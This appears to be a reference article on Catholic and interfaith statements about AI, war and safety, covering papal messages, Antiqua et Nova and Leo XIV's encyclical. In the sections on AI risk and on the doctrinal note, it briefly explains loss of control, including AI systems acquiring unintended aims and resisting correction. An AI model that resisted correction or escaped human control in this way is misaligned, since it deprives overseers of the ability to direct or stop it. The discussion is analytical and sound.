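# Religious and papal statements on AI, peace and safety

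## Who speaks for a religion, and the terms of the debate

Religious statements on artificial intelligence (AI) are the messages, teaching documents, resolutions and joint declarations in which popes, churches and interfaith bodies say how people should build, use and restrain the technology. The most prominent come from the Catholic Church. Pope Francis devoted his peace message for 1 January 2024 to AI, and his successor, Leo XIV, made it the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Other Christian churches, and Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders, have also issued or signed statements. These statements are mostly about war, work, truth and power, and the people who issue them claim little technical expertise. When Leo presented his encyclical, he said that the Church does "not possess technical answers", as Catholic News Service reported in *In first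 encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

How much such a statement counts for depends on who issued it and whom it obliges, and religions differ greatly on both points.

### The Holy See in law and diplomacy

The Holy See, often called "the Vatican", is the central government of the Catholic Church. It is distinct from the Vatican City State, a small territory in Rome that Italy and the Holy See established by the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The Holy See is much older and does not depend on that territory. It ruled no land between 1870, when the Kingdom of Italy annexed the pope's territories, and 1929, yet it continued to conclude treaties and exchange ambassadors. Lawyers disagree about why it could do so. Some point to recognition by other states, some to the Church's spiritual role, and some hold that its legal standing lapsed until the 1929 treaty restored it. There is little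 dispute that the Holy See now has rights and duties in international law much like those of a state, and it has diplomatic relations with about 180 states.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since April 1964. Palestine is the only other non-member state with that status. Papal diplomats attend the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, where they can speak but not vote. The campaign group Catholics for Choice has argued since 1995 that a religious organisation should not sit among governments. No state has taken up the group's campaign, and in 2004 the General Assembly strengthened the Holy See's position.

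No other religion has a government of this kind. This matters for AI because the Holy See can send a delegation to treaty talks on weapons and join the resulting treaty. In September 2026 Cardinal Pietro Parolin, who heads papal diplomacy as Secretary of State, told the United Nations that control of such powerful tools must not stay with "a select few", according to *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The Holy See's diplomatic standing allowed him to address the governments there but did not oblige them to act on what he said.

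### How much weight a papal text carries

Catholics call the Church's teaching authority the Magisterium, and not everything that comes from it binds them equally. The Vatican (1990), in an instruction on the work of theologians, sorted teaching by the response that it requires:

- An infallible declaration that a doctrine belongs to divine revelation calls for faith.
- A truth that the Church proposes "in a definitive way" calls for firm acceptance.
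- Teaching without that definitive character calls for "religious submission of will and intellect", which means a sincere inward effort to agree and more than outward compliance.
- Interventions on open questions often mix firm principles with judgments about changing circumstances. Loyal acceptance is still the rule, but a theologian may question their timing, their form and even their content, and the Vatican conceded that some have had deficiencies.

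No pope has made an infallible declaration about AI. An encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, is among the most authoritative documents he issues, but the claims in *Magnifica Humanitas* do not all carry the same authority. The encyclical applies settled Catholic doctrine to a new case when it says that every person has a dignity no machine shares. Leo's statements about the AI industry and the rules governments should adopt depend on facts that may change. A Catholic who thinks the pope has misjudged the labour market is not rejecting doctrine, as one who denied the dignity of workers would be.

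A doctrinal note comes from one or more Vatican departments, called dicasteries. The main example on AI is *Antiqua et Nova*, which two dicasteries published in January 2025. The encyclical ranks higher than this note, but the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* probably overstates the difference when it treats the step between them as a leap in authority. Under the 1990 instruction, a text from the doctrinal office that the pope expressly approves shares in his ordinary teaching, and Francis had approved *Antiqua et Nova*.

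Messages and addresses carry less weight than encyclicals. A message is a written text for an occasion, and an address is a speech to a particular audience. The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006) quotes both alongside encyclicals and council documents, and cautions that these texts differ in authority, but it gives no rule for ranking a message against an address. The 1990 instruction offers a more useful test based on the kind of document, its wording, and how insistently the Church repeats the point.

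Leo's statements in 2026 show how the test works. He told reporters on the papal plane that experts' worries about AI were not "fake news", which IBTimes UK also reported, but that comment has almost no doctrinal weight. His demand that people keep control of decisions over life and death carries more. He made it in his peace message for 1 January 2026, repeated the concern to the Vatican's office for interreligious dialogue, as Interris reported in *Leone XIV*, and raised it with a meeting of scientists, as Mediafax reported in *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. None of those texts would settle much alone, but together with the encyclical they make it hard for a Catholic to dismiss the demand as a passing opinion.

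### Religions without a central authority

Most religions have no leader who could issue the equivalent of a papal encyclical. In Sunni Islam, a qualified scholar may give a fatwa, a legal opinion, which Muslims follow if they accept that scholar's authority. Rabbis issue rulings for the communities that recognise them. Hindus and Buddhists belong to many lineages with no common head. Much of Christianity is similar. The Orthodox churches govern themselves and honour the Patriarch of Constantinople as first among equals, while the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passes resolutions that do not bind its self-governing congregations.

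An interfaith declaration on AI therefore commits its signatories and, at most, the institutions that authorised them to sign. A headline that "Muslims" or "Buddhists" have endorsed a set of AI principles is usually based on a handful of signatures. Claims about Catholics also call for some caution, because a papal document is evidence of what the Church teaches, not of what more than a billion Catholics believe.

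### The World Day of Peace

Paul VI began the World Day of Peace in 1968, and popes have marked it every 1 January since. Each year the pope publishes a message on a theme he chooses. The Vatican announces the theme months ahead and normally releases the text in December. Francis's message on AI, for the 57th World Day of Peace, appeared on 14 December 2023. At the launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the department responsible, said the message is usually addressed to heads of state, political authorities and leaders in civil society. He said Francis was appealing this time to everybody else as well, and he urged people not to leave AI "to the owners and the developers", as the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development recorded in *World Day of Peace 2024*.

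The message is therefore more like an open letter to governments than a ruling for believers. For the 60th World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2027, Leo has chosen the theme "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility" (*60th World Day of Peace theme*, from the Catholic news service ICN).

### Four principles and a diagnosis

Popes base their arguments about AI on Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society, the economy and politics. Its usual starting point is *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labour. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of that text (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *The social and economic message of Benedict XVI's Caritas in Veritate* (Puggioni, 2013) takes four basic principles from the *Compendium*.

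**Human dignity** is the worth that each person has regardless of usefulness, ability or behaviour. In the speech that Mediafax reported, Leo gives the example of someone whose name goes onto a military target list or into a border-control database. Even if the entry is accurate, the officials who act on it may have stopped treating that individual as a person.

The **common good** is the set of social conditions that lets all people, alone and in groups, flourish. The Vatican's *Compendium* ties it to the belief that God gave the earth's goods to everyone, and extends that belief to knowledge and technology. In this teaching, private property remains legitimate, but owners have duties to others. For example, if a single firm owns a system that monitors crops from satellite images and sells it only to large estates, most farmers gain nothing even though the technology works.

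**Subsidiarity** is the principle that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them well, and that larger bodies should help smaller ones without absorbing them. A school's teachers and parents can decide whether pupils use a chatbot as a tutor, so a ministry or software company should not decide for them. But no school or town can find out whether a new AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, so that task falls to a national or international body. The Vatican allows the state to step in where smaller groups cannot cope, but for no longer than necessary. That time limit suits temporary intervention better than permanent oversight, so Catholics who want a permanent AI regulator have to argue that no smaller body could ever do its job.

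**Solidarity** is the principle that people owe something to one another across distance and class, above all to those whose hardship makes other people's comfort possible. At the launch of the encyclical, the theologian Leocadie Lushombo drew attention to the mining in the Global South that supplies minerals for data centres, Catholic News Service reported. By this principle, a company that buys processors for data centres has some responsibility for the miners, and arguably so does a customer who uses a chatbot.

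Francis attributed what goes wrong to the "technocratic paradigm", by which he meant the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. If a health insurer used a model to rank patients by the expected cost of treating them, an engineer might ask whether the predictions were accurate or biased. Francis's objection would hold even if they were flawless, because somebody let cost decide who gets care without anyone asking whether it should.

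### Three kinds of AI risk

People in this debate use "AI risk" for quite different things, and they talk past one another as a result.

Misuse means that a person uses a working system to do harm, such as when a criminal has it write malicious code or a security service has it track dissidents. The remedies are familiar and include criminal law and limits on who gets access.

Ordinary use of AI can also cause harm that no one intends. For example, a hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions can keep rejecting the kinds of applicants the company used to reject. Christian Barone, a theologian at the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, warned in connection with the 2024 message that the way AI systems collect data can worsen racial and cultural discrimination. Other such harms include job losses and a child's attachment to a chatbot that its makers designed to hold attention.

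Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The danger comes from the system's own behaviour, which departs from what its makers wanted. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch and called aspects of advanced systems "mysterious, even unsettling", according to Catholic News Service. Researchers keep finding behaviour in their models that they do not fully understand. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, although makers may still be able to switch off a system that puzzles them.

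Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers intend. It addresses loss of control much more than misuse, since a surveillance system that reliably does what a dictator wants is aligned in this narrow sense. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many safety researchers fear that humanity could not control one, and some consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

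An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A drone sent to find and destroy any vehicle of a certain type is one, but a drone whose pilot watches a screen and fires the missile is not. Such a weapon needs nothing close to superintelligence. A commander could send it against civilians, its sensors could mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, or it could keep attacking after its operators could no longer recall it.

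### Main events to December 2026

- **About 2016:** Church leaders and Silicon Valley executives begin the Minerva Dialogues, private conversations that Catholic News Service described in May 2026 as nearly a decade old.
- **February 2020:** Microsoft and IBM sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life.
- **14 December 2023:** The Vatican releases Francis's message on AI and peace for 1 January 2024.
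- **June 2024:** Francis speaks about AI to the G7 summit of leading industrial democracies in Italy.
- **July 2024:** Leaders from several Asian and other religions sign the Rome Call in Hiroshima.
- **January 2025:** Two Vatican dicasteries publish *Antiqua et Nova*.
- **May 2025:** The cardinals elect Leo XIV after Francis's death in April.
- **October 2025:** Religious figures join scientists in signing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.
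- **1 January 2026:** In his World Day of Peace message, Leo criticises the handing of life-and-death decisions to machines.
- **15 May 2026:** Leo signs *Magnifica Humanitas*.
- **25 May 2026:** Leo presents the encyclical at the Vatican and says that AI must be "disarmed".
- **11 August 2026:** The Vatican announces "disarming technology" as the next peace-day theme, as Mares (2026) reported in *Vatican announces 'disarming technology' will be theme of next World Day*.
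- **September 2026:** Leo defends experts' warnings about AI, and Parolin raises autonomous weapons at the United Nations.
- **Before November 2026:** Leo gives scientists five principles for AI and urges the states due to meet in Geneva that month to act towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Mediafax reported.
- **2 December 2026:** ABC Color, in *El papa pide a los premios Nobel que ayuden a que la IA sea un instrumento de Paz* (2026), reports Leo's appeal to Nobel Peace laureates meeting in Rome to help make AI an instrument of peace.

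## Pope Francis on artificial intelligence and peace

Francis signed his message for the 57th World Day of Peace on 8 December 2023, and the Vatican released it six days later. The message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), moves in eight short sections from the biblical idea that human skill comes from God to a call for a binding treaty. It contains an argument, though parts of it read like a list of worries. Francis makes some claims about what technology is, describes several ways AI could lead to conflict, and uses these points to make demands of governments, developers and schools.

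### What he assumes about technology

Francis starts from the view that technology is never neutral. Engineers choose which problems to work on and what counts as success, and their choices reflect the values of the people and culture around them. For example, a bank that builds a model to approve loans has to decide whether wrongly refusing a good applicant is as bad as lending to someone who defaults, which is a moral decision even if everyone at the bank treats it as a technical one.

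He also calls AI systems "socio-technical systems", meaning that their effects depend on their design, the aims of their owners and developers, and the situations in which they are used. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or identify people at a demonstration, so inspecting the code alone would miss most of its effects.

Pope Francis writes that nobody should presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically. He thinks self-interest, the desire for profit and the thirst for power tempt everyone, so he is not accusing designers of bad faith, but he thinks a society should not depend on its engineers to resist these temptations. If human choices determine what AI does, and people cannot assume those choices will be good, someone outside the company that builds it has to check them.

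The claim about neutrality supports Francis's argument less than it seems to, because a developer with excellent values can still build a harmful system by accident. Francis partly covers this case in section 4. He writes that algorithms can reproduce the prejudices of the places their data come from, and that as they grow faster and more complex, it gets harder to understand why they produced a particular result. Both problems can arise without a bad motive, and they support his case for outside checks better than the point about values does.

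### How AI could lead to conflict

Francis's argument about AI and peace depends heavily on what "peace" means. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, restates the Catholic view in paragraph 98 that peace is more than the absence of war and requires justice, free communication and respect for persons. Augustine called it "the tranquility of order". By that definition, a state that spies on its citizens and ranks them lacks peace even without armed conflict. A defence minister is more likely to mean only the absence of armed conflict, and in that sense each of Francis's arguments that AI leads to conflict needs further steps, which he mostly leaves out.

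The first risk Francis raises, in section 3, is disinformation. Some AI systems write fluent text that may be false, and they "hallucinate", meaning they produce plausible statements with no basis. Francis worries about interference in elections and about people using such systems to spread false news, which makes the public distrust the media. This threatens peace only if the false material reaches many people, they believe it or stop believing true reports as well, and their beliefs push a government or a crowd towards violence. AI must also make a real difference, since people were starting fights with rumours and forged documents long before it existed.

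Two short wars in 2025 offer a partial test. In May, while India and Pakistan were fighting, a fabricated video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. In June, AI-generated footage of missile damage and downed jets spread widely during the war between Israel and Iran. These convincing fakes reached large audiences, including newsrooms, but they did not start either war. India struck after gunmen massacred tourists in Kashmir, and Israel struck after years of dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Both wars ended in ceasefires within two weeks. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that AI disinformation adds confusion to wars that have other causes.

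A gradual loss of public trust is harder to rule out, because brief wars provide little evidence about it. In paragraph 88, the Vatican predicted that deepfakes, which are false but realistic images or recordings of people, would lead the public to question everything, increasing polarisation and conflict. Scientists share some of this concern. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, noted in Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) that the International AI Safety Report, which scientists and policymakers released at about the same time, lists misinformation among the risks. To test the Vatican's prediction, researchers would need to track trust in the same countries over a long period and separate the effect of AI from that of partisan media and ordinary political anger.

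In section 5 Francis expects AI to help decide who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance. He warns that surveillance and social credit systems, which score people on their conduct, could rank citizens and cause "power conflicts". Low scores would lead to violence only if they carried a serious penalty with no appeal and fell mainly on one ethnic, religious or regional group, whose members could then organise around a shared grievance. But a state that watches everyone closely is also good at stopping revolts, so the likelier result may be tyranny without open conflict, which would fail Augustine's test of peace but not appear in any count of wars. Francis also objects that, whether or not it leads to conflict, a score ties people to their past and leaves no room for mercy or for the possibility that they will change.

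In sections 4 and 5, Francis writes that machines are quickly taking over jobs that only people used to do, and he sees a substantial risk that a few will benefit while many become poorer. If knowledge and wealth become concentrated among a few people, he writes, democracy and peaceful coexistence are in danger. For AI to lead to violence in this way, its gains would have to go mostly to its owners, with little reaching workers as wages or customers as lower prices. Governments would also have to fail to tax and share those gains, perhaps because the owners are in another country. Finally, the people who lost out would have to turn to violence rather than vote for someone new, emigrate or put up with it. This last step is the least certain, since many very unequal countries have stayed free of war for decades.

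The Vatican later added two points to this in the doctrinal note. The first, in paragraph 53, concerns power as well as money. A few companies control the main AI applications and could use them to steer public opinion in favour of their own industry. The second, in paragraph 68, goes beyond the loss of particular jobs to the possibility that human labour as such could lose its economic value. If that happened, ordinary people would also lose the power to strike, one of their main peaceful ways of forcing a settlement. This conclusion is not in the note, but it would strengthen Francis's case considerably.

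In section 6, Francis writes that remote-controlled weapons have made the devastation of war less visible to those who cause it and have lightened their sense of responsibility. This threatens peace if leaders now hold back from war partly because they fear casualties on their own side or feel the weight of killing, and if machines remove both restraints. The threat also depends on whether rivals can copy the technology. The Vatican makes the point more directly in paragraph 99, arguing that autonomous weapons make war easier to choose, which goes against the rule that war must be a last resort, and could set off an arms race. Francis does not answer two possible objections, that a strong robotic force deters attack and that accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders. He separately makes the moral argument that a machine can never be responsible for a killing, which would apply even if autonomous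 weapons made war rarer.

Finally, Francis warns that sophisticated weapons could end up "in the wrong hands" and help terrorists or people who want to bring down legitimate governments. AI increases this danger only if attackers can buy, steal or copy something they could not have made themselves, and if defenders gain less from the same technology. Software meets the first condition more easily than tanks or missiles do, because copying it costs almost nothing. However, Francis is writing about weapons in general and does not discuss what a criminal or terrorist could do with an ordinary commercial AI model.

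### The sense of limit

Francis thinks these dangers all come from the technocratic paradigm. In section 4, he writes that it lacks a "sense of limit". He uses the phrase for two ideas, one about knowledge and one about how to live.

Francis argues that the world is too varied for anyone to calculate completely. Algorithms give statistical approximations of the future, and something always escapes measurement. A probation service might have a good estimate of how often people with a certain record reoffend and still not know what one man will do next year. An official with a sense of limit would treat the estimate as one piece of information about him and not let it decide the case.

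Francis's idea about how to live is more religious. He holds that human beings find fulfilment by accepting that they are mortal and receiving life as a gift. He warns that people who try to overcome every limit through technology, in an "obsessive desire to control everything", risk losing control over themselves and ending up under a "technological dictatorship". The people he describes control every machine but are no longer free, because they cannot stop wanting more power over the world. AI safety researchers, by contrast, usually use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer control AI systems.

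A reader with no religious belief can easily accept the point about knowledge, but the point about mortality is harder to accept without some idea of creation. It is also hard to apply, because Francis offers no rule for telling a limit worth respecting from a disease worth curing. He does not want people to accept every limit that nature sets, since he opens the same message by giving thanks for technologies that have cured "countless ills". The Vatican's later note criticizes transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits, for treating the body as an obstacle when in Catholic teaching it is part of the person.

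### What Francis asked for

Francis does not trust good intentions, so he wants governments to create or strengthen bodies that examine the ethical issues and protect people who use AI or are affected by it. He does not say whether these bodies should be national or international, or whether they could take a product off the market, so either an advisory committee or a powerful regulator would fit his wording.

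Francis wants developers to practice "ethics by design", which means considering ethics from the start of research through testing, production, distribution and marketing. He calls this ethical development of algorithms "algor-ethics", a word that companies working with the Vatican had already adopted in a set of pledges. For example, a firm building a hiring tool would ask at the outset whether software should rank applicants at all. If it waited until launch to check for bias, it would find that question much harder to raise.

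Francis says schools and universities should teach critical thinking about what people find online and what AI produces. This is his main answer to disinformation, and probably his weakest, because it relies on people being able to spot a fake. As fakes improve, readers will have to rely more on knowing where something came from, which requires institutions they trust as well as critical thinking.

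Francis's boldest request is for a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI in its many forms. He was joining a growing number of people who wanted global rules, according to AP's *Pope, once a victim of AI-generated imagery, calls for treaty* (2023). No treaty of that breadth existed when he wrote. He wants one because AI crosses borders while each state can regulate only at home, and he wants it to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. He does not discuss who would inspect an AI laboratory, what would happen to a state that broke the rules, or whether one agreement could sensibly cover uses as different as missile guidance and educational software.

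He also asks that the poor, the powerless and others who usually go unheard take part in debates about regulation. This is partly a matter of justice, but it also follows from his premise that a system's effects depend on the situation in which people use it. A farmer who was denied a loan by software therefore knows something about the software that its designer does not.

### The address to the G7

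Six months later, Francis spoke to G7 leaders and their guests at a summit in southern Italy. He read only part of his five-page speech because of time limits, but the whole text went into the official record, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The full version, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024), kept the main argument of the peace message and sharpened it in several places.

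Francis distinguishes between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose, in that it picks one of several options using set criteria or statistical patterns. Francis says that only human beings can decide, because a decision requires judgment about what is good in the circumstances, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. His example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend, and ethnic origin, education or even an unpaid parking fine may affect the result. Francis fears that the judge will come to treat the estimate as final, although people can change in ways that no record predicts.

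Francis went further on weapons than he had in the peace message, where he asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He told the leaders that they should reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

He also came closer to the worries of AI safety researchers. He called AI an unusual tool because, unlike a knife, which stays under the control of the person holding it, AI can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, make choices independently of its user. He said that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced systems will have them fully under control, and that programs would probably soon communicate with one another to improve their performance. This was new, since the peace message had attributed the danger almost entirely to people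 and their motives. But Francis did not say what might follow from it before moving on to how algorithms work.

Francis told the leaders that generative AI is not really generative because it searches large amounts of data and rearranges what it finds, without developing new ideas. This is mistaken, because a language model normally builds its answer piece by piece from patterns learned in training, rather than by looking up passages and assembling them. The claim that such systems never produce anything new has also become harder to defend. He warned more credibly that a model trained on text that repeats a prejudice thousands of times may reproduce it in confident and attractive prose.

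Francis ended by telling the presidents and prime ministers that everyone has a part in using AI well, but that "the onus is on politics" to make this possible. This fits his view that companies will not exercise the necessary restraint on their own.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and existential risk

The doctrinal note came out on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis approved it. It has 117 numbered paragraphs and is meant chiefly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The ethicist Alexander Filipović describes it as a summary of what the pope and Vatican offices had already said, plus an overall framework (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*). That description fits most of the note, and many paragraphs are largely quotations from Francis. But the note also discusses the most advanced forms of AI, which the peace message had barely addressed.

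| Subject | Francis, 2024 peace message (section) | Vatican, *Antiqua et Nova* (paragraph) |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 3, 7 | 85–89 |
| Surveillance and ranking | 5 | 90–94 |
| Inequality and concentrated power | 4, 5 | 52–54, 64–68 |
| Remote and autonomous weapons | 6 | 99–100 |
| Misuse by malicious people | 6 | 102 |
| Human control over AI systems | 6, on weapons only | 44–46 |
| Artificial general intelligence | none | 9, 104 |
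| Threats to human survival | 1, on technology in general | 101 |

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical single system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. *Antiqua et Nova* reports that many researchers want to build it and that some expect it to lead to superintelligence, but does not say whether either will happen. It maintains that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be carrying out functions, because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a history and a relationship to truth. This claim about the nature of such a machine offers little reassurance about what it could do, since a system that does not "think" in the Vatican's sense might still plan a cyberattack better than any human being.

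Paragraph 101, the best-known passage on extreme risk, states that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that can destroy on a large scale, and that "some AI researchers" therefore fear an "existential risk" to entire regions or even to humanity. It says this danger "demands serious attention", but it attributes the fear to unnamed researchers and does not endorse a particular estimate or forecast.

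Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova* describes a catastrophe caused by weapons. Many AI safety researchers worry more about a general-purpose system that picks up harmful aims during training and resists correction, which could happen in a company that never makes weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* touches on that possibility in paragraph 45, far from its discussion of war. The paragraph says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but also that people's ability to control the systems may diminish as they learn more independently. Alignment researchers doubt the first statement, since a developer can train a model towards one goal and get a system that pursues a slightly different one. Connecting paragraphs 45 and 101 would have produced something close to the standard argument for existential risk from AI.

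*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 102 that the theoretical risks deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with malicious intentions will misuse the technology. It cites past atrocities as evidence and refers back to the passage in the peace message about weapons in the wrong hands. History is good evidence that people will abuse power but is much less helpful in judging a danger that has no precedent, so the ranking rests more on the familiarity of misuse than on any comparison between the two.

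Independent Catholic News reported that Francis had called for a ban on autonomous weapons because they pose an existential risk, but the reason given in paragraph 100 of the note is that they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Existential risk comes up only in the next paragraph, as a concern of researchers. The moral reason would still apply if every expert agreed that humanity's survival was safe. The note's treatment of AGI and catastrophic risk also won some credit among people who worry about advanced AI. *What the Pope got wrong*, Transformer's critique of Leo XIV's encyclical, described it as better than the encyclical's.

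### The message to the Paris summit

Francis's last major statement on AI was a letter to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He signed it on 7 February, ten days after the doctrinal note appeared. The letter was hopeful, as was Francis (2025), *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, in which he told the World Economic Forum in January that AI could help to bring peoples together.

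Most of what was new in *Message of the Holy Father Francis to the President* (Francis, 2025) concerned development. Francis asked the summit to work towards a "platform of public interest" on AI, so that every nation could use the technology to fight poverty and protect its own culture and languages. He also wanted every people to be able to contribute to the data that AI systems learn from. Speakers of a language that hardly appears in the training data will get worse answers from a chatbot, and young speakers may switch to English to use one. He did not say who would pay for the platform or run it.

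He repeated his call for human control over AI's choices and praised the use of AI to protect the environment, but reminded participants that it uses a great deal of energy. He also hoped that later summits would look more closely at how AI affects relationships, information and education. The letter does not discuss existential risk, autonomous weapons or a binding treaty, all of which the Vatican considered urgent. Francis did mention the doctrinal note, and he quoted from the section of the peace message in which he had called for the treaty. He may have left these subjects out of tact towards a host who wanted to talk about action and opportunity.

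### The case that the message is too vague

Critics can reasonably complain that the peace message contains no evidence, no probabilities and hardly any priorities. All sixteen footnotes refer to Church documents, and fourteen refer to Francis's own writings and speeches. He says that disinformation, discrimination, election interference and several other harms "risk fueling conflicts", but he does not cite a conflict that any of them fuelled or say which harm worries him most, though he does ask that jobs and just wages be "a high priority". An official with money for one new programme could not tell from the message whether to spend it on election security, retraining workers or arms control.

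Early readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, made a version of this complaint. Under a post by corruptedCatapillar (2023), *Pope Francis shares thoughts on responsible AI development*, one commenter found little to disagree with but wondered whether the message was "too vague to have a high impact". A Catholic reader answered that this was just how the Vatican writes, but made the more serious criticism that the Church still did not understand how powerful new AI models would become. These are passing remarks, but they identify the problem well. A commentator on the Catholic site Exaudi also questioned Francis's priorities, asking why he had written about AI while there was war in Gaza and Ukraine and gunmen were killing Christians in Nigeria.

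At the launch, Cardinal Czerny in effect answered that last question by asking reporters to imagine that a similar call to responsibility had come at the beginning of the industrial revolution, according to Rome Reports' *Artificial intelligence*. A warning is most useful before factories and habits are in place, although there is least evidence to cite at that stage.

The broader defence is that a peace message gives moral guidance to governments and believers, who would not look to a pope for a risk assessment. According to Catholic News Service's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023), Czerny said AI is acceptable if it serves the common good, protects the value of each person and promotes fundamental rights. Someone can apply that standard without knowing the odds of a catastrophe, because if it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, it is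 wrong however often it happens.

This defence works for Francis's moral claims but much less well for his predictions. When he writes that inequality or disinformation will endanger peace, he is making a claim about cause and effect, which needs evidence whoever makes it. The Vatican could have found some, since one of the speakers who presented the message alongside Czerny was Barbara Caputo, a professor of AI at the Turin Polytechnic (caption to Chelvachandran and Czerny's commentary, *Navigating the AI Seas*). The doctrinal note is only a little better. It cites United Nations bodies on education and climate but offers no data on how AI affects the chance of war.

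Maynard compared the note with the International AI Safety Report. He read the report as a catalogue of external threats and the note as a description of what AI might do to truth, human dignity and moral judgment, and he thought each was incomplete without the other. Using the two documents together is sensible for a minister, who must still decide what to do when they conflict, for instance when a medical system saves more lives than doctors do but takes treatment decisions out of human hands. In paragraph 74 the Vatican insists that such decisions must stay with people, but it does not consider how many more patients might die as a result.

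## Pope Leo XIV and the call to "disarm" AI

Two days after his election on 8 May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum*, and the Church now faced another. In this one, he said, AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

### The earlier Leo

The title *Rerum Novarum* means "of new things". The new things of 1891 were factories, crowded industrial cities and a large class of workers who had nothing to sell but their labour. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but also taught that a wage should be enough to live on, that workers could form associations, and that the state should protect them when nobody else did. He did not ask anyone to close the factories. Similarly, Leo XIV wants people to keep developing AI, but on different terms.

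In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) judged the present change to be as large as the one Leo XIII saw, with consequences that might be greater. The comparison has limits, because Leo XIV is writing much earlier in the history of AI than Leo XIII was in the history of industry. By 1891 Britain had had cotton mills for more than a century, and anyone could go and see what they did to people. Leo XIV has a better chance of affecting how AI develops, but less evidence of what it will do. The old remedies may not work either. Factory workers could strike because their employers needed them, but a union is of little use to people whose employer has replaced them all with software.

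In his first months as pope, Leo talked mostly about what machines lack. In June 2025, he told parliamentary delegations from 68 countries that AI should serve people, not diminish or replace them, and contrasted its "static memory" with the creative memory of humans (24.hu's *Leó pápa a mesterséges intelligencia veszélyeire figyelmezteti a politikusokat*, 2025). In a message to a conference on AI that year, he wrote that having access to data is different from being intelligent, and that intelligence involves openness to ultimate questions (USCCB's *Pope: Intelligence is seeking life's true meaning*). He was especially concerned about young people, who have more information available to them than any earlier generation but still need to mature. In July, he told an interviewer that he had refused someone's request to create an artificial version of him (USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope'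 idea, explains concerns about AI*).

In his first peace message, in December 2025, Pope Leo XIV criticised private economic and financial interests for pushing countries towards military technology, including AI, and so feeding what he called the "irrationality" of deterrence (The Independent's *Pope blasts 'irrationality' of military deterrence in first annual peace message*). The encyclical he published five months later is much closer to this criticism than to his remarks about memory.

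### Babel and Jerusalem

In paragraphs 7 to 10 of *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), Leo compares two building projects in the Bible to set out the choice he thinks people face. In Genesis, people who share one language build a tower at Babel to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. The other project is led by Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who returned to Jerusalem in the fifth century BC, found its walls in ruins and persuaded the discouraged inhabitants to rebuild them. Different families and trades each repaired a stretch.

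In August 2026, Leo explained to a network of Catholic members of parliament how he reads the two stories. He told them that in a new Babel, power, efficiency and control would hide the human person from view, and that the alternative is a civilisation in which technology helps every person to develop (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). At the launch in May, he had said that Nehemiah's walls do not justify closing anyone out, and had talked about northern Peru, where he was a missionary. After floods destroyed houses and roads there in 2017, he learned that rebuilding also meant restoring trust among the people affected.

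Both projects are large and need skilled builders, so the comparison does not support Catholics who would rather have no AI at all. Leo objects to a small group choosing the plan for everyone else. In the story of Nehemiah, the families of Jerusalem could each take charge of a piece of wall because a government supported the whole project. The Persian king gave Nehemiah permission, an escort and timber from the royal forest. This royal support also suits Leo's politics, though he did not mention it at the launch.

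### Companies stronger than states

Leo says in paragraphs 5 and 95 that private actors now hold technological power greater than that of many states. This is true of some kinds of power, since a few companies can outspend most governments on AI research and hire the specialists a regulator would need. But no company can tax, conscript or imprison anyone, and a large state can still fine a company or break it up.

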